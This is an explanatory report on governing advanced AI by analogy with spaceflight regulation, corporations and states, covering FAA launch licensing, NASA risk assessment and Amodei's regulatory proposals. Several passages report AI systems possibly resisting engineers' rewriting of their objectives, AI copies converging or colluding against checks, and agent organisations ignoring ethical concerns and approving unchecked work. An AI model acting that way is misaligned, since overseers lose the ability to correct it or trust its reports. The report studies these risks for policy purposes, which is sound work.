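# Lessons for governing advanced AI from the control of spaceflight, corporations and states

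## What is being compared, and what the comparison is used to argue

People who argue about how to oversee very capable artificial intelligence often appeal to three kinds of institution that already manage something powerful and not human: the agencies that run or license spaceflight, the business corporation, and the state. Nobody has governed a superintelligence, meaning an AI system, or a group of them, that far outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks, so evidence about how that might go has to come from other cases. The same comparisons shape disputes about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, where answers are needed now. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called in writing for regulation of frontier AI, within five weeks of one another. During those weeks, the US government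 twice stepped in to restrict or delay access to such models.

In this report, an artificial agent is an entity that people have made, such as a corporation, a state or an AI system, and that pursues goals and acts in its own name. Economists and lawyers also use "agent" for a party that carries out a task delegated by a principal and may have different interests. In this sense, shareholders are principals and their company's managers are agents. Voters and governments have much the same relationship. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers or society intend. To many writers, this resembles the problem that principals have long had with their agents, with AI as a new kind of agent.

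### The form of the argument, and a test for it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an argument by analogy in three steps. A source case S resembles a target case T in certain known respects; S has a further feature Q; so T also has Q, or something like it. For example, S could be a corporation and T a superintelligence. Both are artificial, pursue goals and can do more than any single person. The argument would then be that because law keeps corporations more or less within bounds, it can do the same for a superintelligence. The conclusion of such an argument never follows with certainty, and it is hard to judge how much the similarities support it.

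That depends on how the properties are related, not on how many resemblances there are. In 1785 Thomas Reid observed that other planets orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons, as the Earth does, and inferred that they might well support life too. Peter Achinstein, a philosopher of science, gave a more extreme example. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments, but flocks of white swans give no reason to conclude that congruent lines come in clusters. The psychologist Dedre Gentner, in *Analogy* (2025), defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike.

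In a 1966 account described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary Hesse set out the two cases in an analogy as two columns. Horizontal relations are similarities between the columns, and vertical relations connect properties within a single column. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal. The shared properties must play some part in causing the feature that the argument carries over to the target, the case it draws a conclusion about. The analogy fails if the target lacks a property essential to that causal explanation. This is probably too strict as a general rule. It would exclude analogies in mathematics, and also Benjamin Franklin's 1749 prediction that pointed rods would attract lightning, which he based on twelve properties shared by lightning and laboratory electricity.

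Hesse's condition is about right, though, for borrowed means of control. Someone who proposes to license AI models as regulators license aircraft is relying on licensing to work for AI as it did for aircraft, and so needs to know why it worked for aircraft. The test is whether the property that the two cases share is the one that made control work. A difference between the cases is a disanalogy only if it affects the answer. For example, the fact that corporations have offices and AI systems have data centres matters only if some means of control depends on the offices.

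Courts already reason this way. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill because of a dead snail in her ginger beer. The harm was foreseeable, and she had no chance to examine the contents before drinking. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair caused a lift to fall. Another court refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of its faults. A crane is more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, but the rule did not apply to the crane because its purpose was to protect people who had no chance to examine what harmed them.

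The support an analogy needs also depends on what it is used to argue. Many analogies are used only to argue that an idea is worth investigating, which takes much less support than arguing that it is true. For example, it is hard to fault the claim that liability for AI is worth studying because companies respond to the threat of damages. Concluding that AI systems will respond too requires a full explanation of why companies do, and reason to think the same causes would apply to AI systems.

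### Controllers, controlled agents, and the state as both

Spaceflight, corporations and states play different roles in these arguments, and treating them as if they played the same one causes a good deal of confusion.

In spaceflight, the controllers are space agencies and launch regulators. An agency such as NASA flies dangerous machines and has to satisfy itself that they are safe, while a regulator such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a private company may launch one. A rocket has no aims, so it cannot anticipate an inspection or lobby for a weaker rule, although the firm that built it can do both. Spaceflight therefore offers evidence about how people manage hazardous technology and the organisations that produce it, but very little about how to manage a technology with aims of its own.

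In this comparison, the corporation is the thing being controlled. It is a legal person, which means it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. For a long time English law created corporations one by one, through a royal charter or an act of Parliament; from 1844 anyone could register a company for a fee. Owners, boards, courts and regulators have been trying to keep corporations useful ever since. But corporations also build AI, which complicates the comparison. Tim O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, argues that AI systems will inherit the objectives of the companies that own them. He adds that boards and executives are poor overseers of a profit-seeking company because it pays them in stock options, which gives them the same goal. If O'Reilly is right, how well corporations are controlled directly affects the safety of AI, whether or not the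 analogy holds.

In this comparison, states both exercise control and are subject to it. They write the laws that create and restrain companies, license space launches, and are the obvious candidates to regulate AI. They are also artificial agents with armies and police, and their citizens have spent centuries devising ways to restrain them.

### From Hobbes to Runciman

The idea that the state is a kind of machine is older than the industrial revolution. Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan*, published in 1651 in the aftermath of the English Civil War, by comparing living bodies to watches and other automata. He then described the state as an "Artificiall Man", larger and stronger than a natural man, which people build for their own protection. Hobbes did not think the state was clever, since he held that groups tend to be more foolish than their members, and he wanted a mechanism that would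 run even with a fool in charge.

Benjamin Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, brought the idea into computer science. A leading AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, and Kuipers, an AI researcher, found that corporations fit this definition. They hold knowledge in documents and in employees' heads, draw inferences through business processes, and act on the results. They are also distinct from the people in them, since Apple could fire its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. Kuipers counted governments, churches and unions in the same genus. He asked whether people can still change the laws that made corporations so strong, and was cautiously hopeful, partly because American law lets directors consider people other than shareholders if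 they can justify it by the company's long-term interest. He thought the risk of a takeover by intelligent robots was very small, but he could imagine that a corporation might one day have no humans in it, either as workers or as shareholders.

Two science fiction writers gave the idea a wider audience in December 2017. Charles Stross, in the talk *Dude, you broke the Future!* (2017), called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs and said that whatever a company makes, its implicit goal is to bring in revenue, because without revenue it dies. Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, discussed the imagined AI that pursues one harmless goal until it has wrecked civilisation, and remarked that every technology start-up aspires to such single-mindedness. Like Kuipers, neither man was much worried about such an AI. Stross saw little evidence that self-directed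 AI was coming soon, and Chiang thought a robot that could cook eggs in a stranger's kitchen was still a long way off. All three use the comparison to direct attention to existing companies rather than future machines.

The fullest version of the comparison is in *The Handover* (2023) by David Runciman, a political theorist at Cambridge, who argues that people have already lived through one transfer of control to superhuman artificial agents. He had put the comparison to AI researchers some years earlier, in the conference talk *States, corporations, thinking machines* (2017). In his account, people built modern states from the seventeenth century onwards, and later modern corporations, to make their lives safer and richer. Ancient Rome and the Catholic Church were powerful artificial bodies too, but the modern kind can be copied: the same blueprint works in Denmark and in South Korea, more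 or less regardless of who staffs it. As these machines spread across the planet, economic growth took off after millennia of near stagnation, and life expectancy more than doubled. Runciman calls this the "First Singularity", borrowing the futurists' word for the moment at which AI transforms the human condition. In his view, people also came to depend on entities that have no conscience and could destroy everyone, by war or by ruining the environment.

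In Runciman's account, states and corporations also created AI, since only they had the power to build it. A second transfer would therefore take place in a world that they still dominate. Runciman thinks the outcome will depend on whether states and companies fight for control of AI, or whether all three come to cooperate in ways that leave people out. He doubts that unaided human beings will have much say. He thinks their real choice is which artificial agents to side with, and that they should ask which gives "the best chance of still being us". Blake Smith, reviewing the book in *Cyborgs Old & New*, draws the practical lesson that states and corporations are both a model for understanding AI and the best available means of restraining it, though in their present condition they look unlikely to manage it.

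Smith describes the state and the corporation as "artificial intelligences". Runciman, more carefully, reads Hobbes's state as an artificial agent whose advantage is the scale on which it acts, and which is no smarter than the people who compose it. The history he assembles therefore shows how people have lived with great power, but it is unclear how far it applies to great intelligence. He also concedes that states and corporations have never entirely escaped their human make-up, and that thinking machines may let them do so. That dependence on people may well be what has kept them governable. If so, the comparison breaks down on the question of whether advanced AI can be governed.

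### Four conclusions from one comparison

The most hopeful conclusion is that people have controlled such entities before and can do so again. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued this in a 2019 exchange with other researchers, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He wrote that societies correct children by teaching and adults by laws, and that they even correct "super-human and super-intelligent entities, such as corporations and governments". *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?* (Aleksandr Bowkis, 2025) uses the same precedent to answer the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's worry about the lack of examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. LeCun admitted that the correction of corporations and governments sometimes fails, and thought those failures a more immediate threat to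 humanity than AI. He was confident about machines mostly because engineers can rewrite an AI system's objective directly, whereas law can only reward and punish a company from outside. That may be true, but it is no longer an argument from precedent. Yoshua Bengio, another of the field's founders, replied that future systems might be clever enough to stop engineers from rewriting their objectives.

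Others conclude from the same history that people have controlled these entities badly and should expect to fail with AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asks his audience to think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system with the fixed objective of maximising profit. The NZ Herald quotes him as saying that it "has outwitted the rest of the human race". In their debate, LeCun and Russell drew opposite lessons from the fact that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks. LeCun cited it as proof that people can change a bad objective quickly, while Russell took it as proof that capable people had given a hugely powerful system the wrong objective in the first place. Russell does not regard failure as inevitable; he wants researchers to build systems that are uncertain about what people want. Stross is more pessimistic. He argues that regulators, the usual means of restraining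 corporations, come to serve the firms they regulate and fall behind technology, and that they would fall further behind a true AI.

Chiang draws a different conclusion, that corporations are the real danger. He was troubled by the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon, and held that the doomsayers' fears, though probably genuine, reflect their own inability to see moderation as a virtue. Scott Alexander answered him in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). Alexander agreed that companies and AI systems are alike, since both optimise for a goal without regard for the rest of what people value, but denied that this counts against AI risk. He pointed out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody infers from this that such plants will never exist. The objection is sound, but it does not address Chiang's worry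 about a few very large companies. That worry does not depend on AI being harmless, and it becomes more pressing if those companies are the ones building AI.

The last and most practical use of the comparison is to argue that AI law should copy a particular regulator. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposes the FAA as the model, though he expects that the most powerful systems may later call for a comparison with nuclear materials. This proposal treats an AI model as a dangerous product and its developer as the party to control, so the AI model doesn't have to resemble a corporation or Hobbes's giant. The proposal can therefore draw on the record of regulators and ignore the long argument about artificial agents, at least as long as the AI model behaves like a product.

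## How closely corporations and states resemble a superintelligent agent

A superintelligence far outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who call corporations and states superintelligent usually mean something weaker, that these organisations can do things no individual could. Organisations far outperform people at only some cognitive tasks, and the tasks where they fall short are a large part of why people can control them.

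### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms that superintelligence might take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds into a system that far outperforms any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks at a far higher level, roughly as people do compared with other animals.

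Corporations resemble collective superintelligence more than the other kinds, according to AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, although Bostrom reserved that term for systems far more powerful than any present organisation. A company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because this work can be split into tasks that individual people can do at the same time. But a company could never write an operating system in a minute, however many programmers it hired, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity.

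The most detailed comparison is Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment. It says that firms have most of the abilities of the people in them. They can reason about any subject, plan with the whole situation in view, and understand what other people think well enough to deceive them. They far outperform any individual at work that many people can share. For example, Boeing's best airliner is surely much better than any that one of its engineers could design alone.

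A firm is hardly better than its best employee at work that is hard to divide. If a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at Go in 2010, it could have chosen its strongest player, but the world champion would still have won. Similarly, Garry Kasparov won a game of chess in 1999 against the rest of the world, whose players cooperated over the internet.

Arbital classes corporate strategy with Go rather than with airliner design, which counts against the idea that firms are superintelligent. Companies often choose worse strategies than their cleverest employee would have, and sometimes worse than their chief executive would have. Outsiders can see this happening, since a company's share price often falls just after the company does something stupid. Very few firms have set up internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on outcomes such as whether a product will ship on time,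 perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers.

Firms also have little power to improve their own thinking, since nearly all of it takes place in human brains that they cannot redesign. Attempts to improve it by reorganising tend to produce bureaucracy, although companies do adopt better methods over the decades. An AI system that rewrote its own algorithms would be redesigning the thinking process itself, which no firm can do. The same limits apply to states. A large government has an army and can put more people to work on a problem than any company can, but even a war cabinet is a small group of people limited by human brains.

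### Why more people do not make a faster thinker

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, built a toy model of how much a group gains by pooling ideas. The quality of each person's idea follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the group always picks the best one. On those figures, the best of two ideas averages about 111, the best of a hundred about 150, and the best of a thousand about 165, so the last nine hundred people add only about fifteen points. Miles quotes lower averages for the larger groups, about 125 and 135, but his curve also flattens.

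Real groups do worse than this, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and somebody has to recognise the best one. When the AI program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its move 37 in one game looked like a mistake to an expert commentator but more or less won the game. Miles points out that a company full of Go players would almost certainly have rejected that move even if one of them had suggested it.

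Speed has a stricter limit. Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a job gets when several workers share it:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the fraction of the job that workers can do in parallel, and s is the number of workers. Suppose a job would take one person 100 days, 90% of it divides perfectly, and coordination takes no time. The other ten days of work must still happen in sequence. Ten people would need 19 days, making them about five times as fast as one person. Ten thousand people would need slightly more than ten days, making them at most about ten times as fast, and no number of people could finish in less than ten days. A single worker who thought a hundred times faster would finish in one day, because speed shortens the sequential part too.

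Miles separates throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to respond to any one thing. Companies have enormous throughput, but they cannot react faster than the people in them, and usually react more slowly. He thinks this is a big part of why they can be controlled, since even governments can sometimes move fast enough to deal with them. If he is right, the comparison with a superintelligent agent is weakest on response speed, which matters most to people who want to borrow methods of control. Inspections and court cases work at human speed, and have only ever had to keep up with organisations that also do.

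### Profit as a misaligned goal

Charles Stross and Tim O'Reilly think the important resemblance between corporations and a superintelligent agent is in their goals rather than their abilities. Bostrom imagined an AI system that runs a factory, is told to make as many paperclips as possible, and ends up treating humanity as an obstacle. O'Reilly thinks people have already built "a race of paperclip maximizers" in the form of corporations that maximize profit. He cites fossil fuel companies that deny climate change, food companies that encourage obesity, and Purdue Pharma, which marketed its opioid OxyContin as non-addictive and lobbied regulators to limit the warnings given to doctors. Purdue eventually faced consequences, but only after the damage was largely done. He argues that attempts to add environmental and social goals have had little effect because profit still takes priority.

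These harms are real, and we can learn from them without believing that Purdue was cleverer than its regulators. Miles replies that profit maximisation describes firms only loosely. Economists usefully model people as maximising money too, but people also pursue other goals, and so do the companies they run. Arbital gives some reasons for this. An executive may pass up a profit out of laziness or fear of personal liability. If a company gained by having a rival's chief executive killed, the employees who took the risk would receive only a small part of the benefit. Even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to pursuing a goal that required their own deaths.

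O'Reilly's examples therefore show that an organisation can do great harm that few of its members would choose. These cases are fairly mild, because most of the members have reasons to hold back. An AI system with a bad goal might have no parts with such reasons, so the record of corporations could easily make misalignment look less dangerous than it is.

### Whether the case for catastrophe also condemns corporations

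In 2022 Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, used the same comparison to challenge the case for AI catastrophe. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* takes the standard argument and replaces AI systems with corporations. The resulting argument is that corporations are likely to pursue goals, because goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable. Those goals will probably be terrible for people, because nobody knows how to specify human values or reliably instil a chosen goal, and because an aim such as maximising revenue can be useful for years before it becomes destructive. Corporations are far more capable than individuals, so they will then take control of the future, either suddenly or by accumulating resources. Grace concludes that the argument proves too much, because it points to real problems with corporations but people do not generally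 expect those problems to end humanity.

She anticipates the obvious answers that firms contain people who can restrain them, or that firms are not clever or coherent enough. She says that if those are the reasons, the argument about AI should include them, and its proponents have to show that they do not apply to AI.

That is a fair demand, and her critics have mostly tried to meet it. Their main reply is that a corporation has no clear route to becoming more powerful than everybody else put together, because it employs a small fraction of humanity, can grow only by hiring more people, and becomes harder to coordinate as it grows. AI developers, by contrast, have strong incentives to keep making their systems more capable after they pass human level. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay, *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, adds that conspiracies in large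 companies tend to leak, while an AI would have no trouble coordinating with itself.

Another reply, from Arbital, is that every company operates among rivals, trading partners and governments that are at least as strong as it is, and whose people think at the same speed. An AI system might not have such peers for long. If one project were two months ahead of another when its system began to improve itself at machine speed, that lead could become enormous.

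*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions Grace's choice of evidence because the most powerful human organisations are states, and their record is less comforting. States have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them many times. Some have seized great power and brought disaster on millions, though none has ruled everyone or lasted for ever. Corporations may also look tame partly because states restrain them. No government would let a company own nuclear weapons, and some companies might acquire them if they could. This seems right to me about corporations, because they behave well under states that are more powerful than they are.

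A weaker version of Grace's objection still holds. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but sees no good case that it is overwhelmingly likely, and she thinks much depends on how much thinking AI adds to the world. AI systems that together were slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably could not take over, while systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. The comparison with corporations cannot establish where AI will fall between those extremes, which is an empirical question.

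### Organisations made of AI copies

So far this section has compared a firm of many people with a single AI. But companies already run AI agents in teams, and Dario Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which would itself be a large organisation, made up of copies of a model. Several of the differences between corporations and AI look smaller for such a system, while others look larger.

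The difference between organizations and AI systems shrinks most clearly in coordination. Arbital expected that an AI system could add perfectly cooperative copies of itself as more computing power became available. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested teams of one to five copies of the same model on programming jobs that varied in how easily they could be divided. The teams' gains in speed often fell well below the ceiling set by Amdahl's law. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the median team was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When the agents divided the work themselves, the figure fell to 0.88, which is slower than working alone. These agents overwrote one another's files and spent whole rounds exchanging messages without completing anything. Copies of a model may well share their goals, but each knows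 only its own part of the work, which is enough to cause coordination problems like those in human organizations.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found the same divide between Boeing's kind of work and Kasparov's. It compared single agents with several kinds of team, giving each the same amount of computation. A team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which splits into parts. At planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams also stopped helping once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks in a set. If that pattern holds for stronger models, a superintelligence may have less reason than today's agents to organise itself like a company.

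AI organisations also seem to reproduce some of the moral failures of human ones. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same twelve tasks to single agents and to organisations of agents. Ten were consulting jobs based on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against real companies, such as a request to raise a regional bank's profits. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations served the client's business goals better but followed Anthropic's published ethical standards for its models less closely. Human raters, who did not know whether a proposal came from an organisation or a single agent, gave the organisations an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1 and the single agents 0.72.

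The transcripts suggest why. Once a manager had split up a job, agents with narrow assignments such as financial projections stopped considering the ethics of the whole. When some agents raised concerns by email, others ignored them and then dropped them from later emails. Reviewers approved work without checking it properly. O'Reilly blames stock options for executives' failure to restrain their companies, but these agents had no stock options. Their tasks did involve seeking profit, and the division of labour seems to explain the rest of their behaviour.

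Results with other models are less alarming. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared on the consulting jobs and a task about treating hospital patients, but stayed the same size on a task about recommending news articles. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed no consistent gap. Better members can therefore make a better organisation, but they don't always do so, which means developers need to test the organisation as well as the model.

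Speed and cost are two of the growing differences between AI systems and corporations or states. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how, in February 2026, sixteen copies of Claude wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, for about $20,000 and without active human intervention. The compiler engineer Chris Lattner, in a review quoted by Simon Willison, judged it "a competent textbook implementation". That October, EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* reported that OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research had used 1,946 agents to look for leads in brain-cell data.

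PerturbAI estimates that people would have needed months to a year to do the same work, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026). The estimate exaggerates the agents' advantage because it assumes that people would do the steps one after another. In blind comparisons, experts preferred the team's reports to a single agent's 75% of the time, though this measures how persuasive the reports were rather than whether they were true. Still, no company could recruit nearly two thousand analysts for half an hour and then dismiss them.

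Adding more workers does less to improve quality. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents, run by 35 laboratories, wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. The agents reliably found mistakes when they could run the code, but had few new ideas. They resemble the ten thousand average physicists in this respect. But a company can't copy an Einstein it hires, whereas a developer whose model reached that level could run as many copies as it had computers for.

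The similarity of the copies also has consequences that human organisations rarely face. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents chose between two meaningless options and converged without any reward for agreeing. Agreeing on an arbitrary choice is much easier than plotting against an overseer, so the experiment is weak evidence that AI systems would plot. But some plans for controlling AI rely on AI systems to check each other, which requires the checkers to disagree when one of them is wrong. A company's employees differ in temperament, loyalties and private interests, and although these differences cause their employer a lot of trouble, they also give other people some protection from the company.

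The members of an AI organisation are also far easier to replace than a company's employees. A developer can move the whole organisation from one model to the next, as Shen and colleagues did when they swapped Opus 4.1 for Opus 4.5, while a company has to find better employees one at a time. For now, this gives developers a means of correction that no regulator has ever had over a company. But if an AI organisation controlled its own upgrades, it could improve its thinking in a way that no company can.

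## Permission before launch or release

In the United States, a company needs the FAA's permission to launch a commercial rocket, but no federal law requires a company to get permission before releasing a frontier model. Amodei wants such a law, patterned on the FAA. Whether the FAA is a suitable pattern depends on what it reviews before granting permission. That review is narrower than most people assume and relies heavily on arithmetic.

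### Who permits what in spaceflight

The duty to ask permission comes from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to leave room for companies. As a compromise, Article VI lets companies operate in space but makes each state internationally responsible for what its own companies do there, and requires it to provide "authorization and continuing supervision". Under Article VII and a later convention on liability, a launching state must also pay for damage its rockets cause on the ground in other countries, even if nobody was careless. Governments therefore have good reason to inspect private rockets before they fly. No comparable treaty makes governments pay for the harm that their companies' AI models cause abroad.

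Congress made the Department of Transportation responsible for launch licences in 1984, and the FAA took over the work in 1995. The agency's job is to protect people and property not involved in the launch, along with national security and foreign policy interests. The company is responsible for whether the rocket reaches orbit, so a rocket that explodes over empty ocean may still have complied fully with its licence.

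The law regulates the safety of the people on board much less strictly. Since 2004 Congress has barred the FAA from writing rules for their safety, except in response to a design or practice that has already killed or seriously injured someone on board, or come close to doing so. Congress wanted to let a young industry learn from experience before regulators decided what makes a spacecraft safe. It meant this "learning period" to last eight years but has kept extending it, most recently in 2024, to 1 January 2028. In the meantime, a company has to tell its passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe.

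NASA's astronauts get more protection because NASA is the customer and can set conditions. It certifies any private vehicle that carries them on regular missions. When SpaceX flies a NASA crew to the International Space Station, it therefore needs both an FAA licence, meant to protect people on the ground, and NASA's certification, meant to protect the crew.

### A launch licence from application to decision

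The FAA's current licensing rules are in Part 450 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which took effect in 2021 and replaced four older sets of rules. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Transportation to review Part 450, with the aim of amending or rescinding it so that companies could launch more quickly. The paragraphs below describe the rules as the FAA adopted them.

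The company consults the FAA before it applies. Once the agency accepts an application as complete enough to review, it has 180 days to decide. It asks the Defense and State departments and NASA whether the launch would harm national security, foreign policy or other spacecraft. It also checks the payload, studies the effects on the environment and works out how much insurance the company must carry. If the 180 days pass without a decision, the company still can't launch. A licence can last up to five years and cover many flights, and the FAA can suspend or revoke it.

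The safety review depends on a number called expected casualties, the average number of people a launch would kill or seriously injure if the company repeated it many times. For the public as a whole, the limit is 1 in 10,000 per launch. A separate limit caps the risk to any single person at 1 in a million, so a company cannot satisfy the rules by concentrating the danger on one household.

In its simplest form, the calculation is:

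expected casualties = probability of failure × casualty area × population density

The casualty area is the total area of ground where falling debris would kill or seriously injure anyone standing there. Suppose a rocket has a 2% chance of failing, its debris would have a casualty area of 1,000 square metres, and it flies over land with 10 people per square kilometre. A thousand square metres is 0.001 square kilometres, so a failure would cause 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 casualties on average. Multiplying by the 2% chance of failure gives 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000, which is twice the limit. The company could meet the limit by halving the rocket's chance of failure or by flying over land with half the population density. Launching over the sea is usually easier than either, which is one reason so many launch sites are on coasts.

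A real application adds up thousands of such products. The company simulates how its rocket could go off course or break up at each moment of flight, then works out where the pieces would land and who would be there. It also includes explosions and toxic gases. The physics of falling objects is well understood, and the company can look up where people live in census data. The probability of failure is harder to estimate, particularly for a new rocket. For a vehicle with fewer than two flights, Part 450 requires the company to use the record of other vehicles that were developed and launched in similar circumstances. After that, the company uses the rocket's own record.

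Part 450 also has a safeguard against getting the probability wrong. If a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average, the company generally has to be able to end the flight early, typically by destroying the rocket. A failure of the rocket in the example would cause an average of 0.01. A company that believed this rocket would fail only once in a million flights would easily pass the main test, but would still need a way to end the flight early, unless the rocket had a long enough record to persuade the FAA otherwise.

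From the first licensed launch in 1989 to 2025, no licensed launch killed or seriously injured a member of the public. This record is only weak evidence that the risk was within the limit. A thousand launches, each exactly at the limit, would cause 0.1 casualties on average. Even if the true risk were ten times the limit, there would be a better than one-in-three chance of no casualties in that many launches. Confidence in the system therefore has to come mainly from the risk calculation, which people trust because they have separately tested most of its inputs.

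Companies also have to comply when a regulator refuses permission. In December 2020 SpaceX asked for a waiver to exceed the public risk limit on a test of its Starship rocket. The FAA refused, and SpaceX launched anyway. The agency then required an investigation, and the next test was delayed.

### NASA's 1-in-270 requirement

NASA requires that its commercial crew flights have no more than a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew over a mission of up to 210 days to the space station. Engineers estimate this risk with a method called probabilistic risk assessment, because it would take many hundreds of actual flights to tell a risk of 1 in 270 from a risk of 1 in 150.

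Analysts start by listing events that could begin an accident, such as an engine failure or a leak. For each event, they trace what else would have to go wrong for the crew to die, and assign a probability to each step. Suppose one launch in 100 has an engine failure that forces the crew to escape, and the escape system fails one time in 20. That sequence would kill the crew in one launch in 2,000. The analysts repeat this for every other sequence they can identify and add up the results. The probabilities come from component tests, flight records and models of orbital debris, and from expert judgement where there is nothing better. Analysts then vary the inputs to see how uncertain the total is.

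Before SpaceX's Crew Dragon carried astronauts for the first time, in May 2020, the estimate was 1 in 276, barely inside the requirement. NASA certified the vehicle that November, after reviewing a great deal besides this number. (Boeing's Starliner, the other vehicle NASA chose, had a much harder time.)

An assessment of this kind counts only the failures that someone has thought of. When NASA applied its later methods to the early space shuttle flights, it estimated that each had carried about a 1-in-10 chance of killing the crew, far higher than managers had believed at the time. The figure of 1 in 270 is probably more useful for comparing designs and finding their weakest parts than for predicting the actual risk. But outsiders can still examine the probabilities behind it and identify any they think are wrong.

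### Amodei's proposals for frontier models

Amodei's June 2026 essay compares frontier models to aeroplanes, so he has in mind the part of the FAA that certifies aircraft, not the part that licenses launches. For aircraft, the agency approves the design itself, to protect passengers as well as people below, and lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking. But his argument for regulation is mostly about harm to people who never chose to use the product, which is the kind of harm the launch licence was meant to prevent.

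The proposal would cover only the largest developers. The framework that Amodei's company, Anthropic, published with the essay would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The developer would also need more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development.

A qualified outside body would have to test these models for four risks: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, AI systems acting outside their developers' control, and automated research and development, in which AI speeds up work on AI and so makes the other risks arrive sooner. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If a model did badly, the government could block or reverse its release. Fines would be tied to the company's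 worldwide revenue and would rise for repeat offences. Amodei would confine this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within minutes, whereas nobody can call back a rocket in flight. But once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall them.

Amodei says he did not ask for this earlier because he thought that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew enough about the risks to write good rules. He says Anthropic's voluntary policies had shown that a fixed list of requirements can omit some of the biggest risks while items that matter very little take 95% of the effort. Congress had much the same reason for creating the learning period in spaceflight. But the only people that period exposes to more risk are those who have signed a form and boarded a rocket,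 and it never suspended the rules that protect everybody else. It is therefore a poor precedent for leaving frontier models unregulated while the public bears the risk.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and set out five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and control over the pace of the whole industry. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and before release. Outside evaluators would work in the company with "roughly employee-like access", an arrangement closer to NASA's long involvement in building Crew Dragon than to an FAA licence review. The government could block training and internal use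 as well as release.

The speed limit targets full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system keeps improving its own capabilities without human involvement. A developer with a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has already adopted a voluntary 14-day wait and postponed training its next model from November to January. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability.

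The November additions correct a weakness in the June plan. A half-built rocket in a factory doesn't endanger people in the next state, so it makes sense to require permission at launch. But a frontier model can write code, use computers and help design its successor while it is still inside the company. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. A rule that applied only to releases might never cover those models. Extending it to internal use would cover them, but regulators would then have to detect activity that, unlike a rocket launch, a company can keep private.

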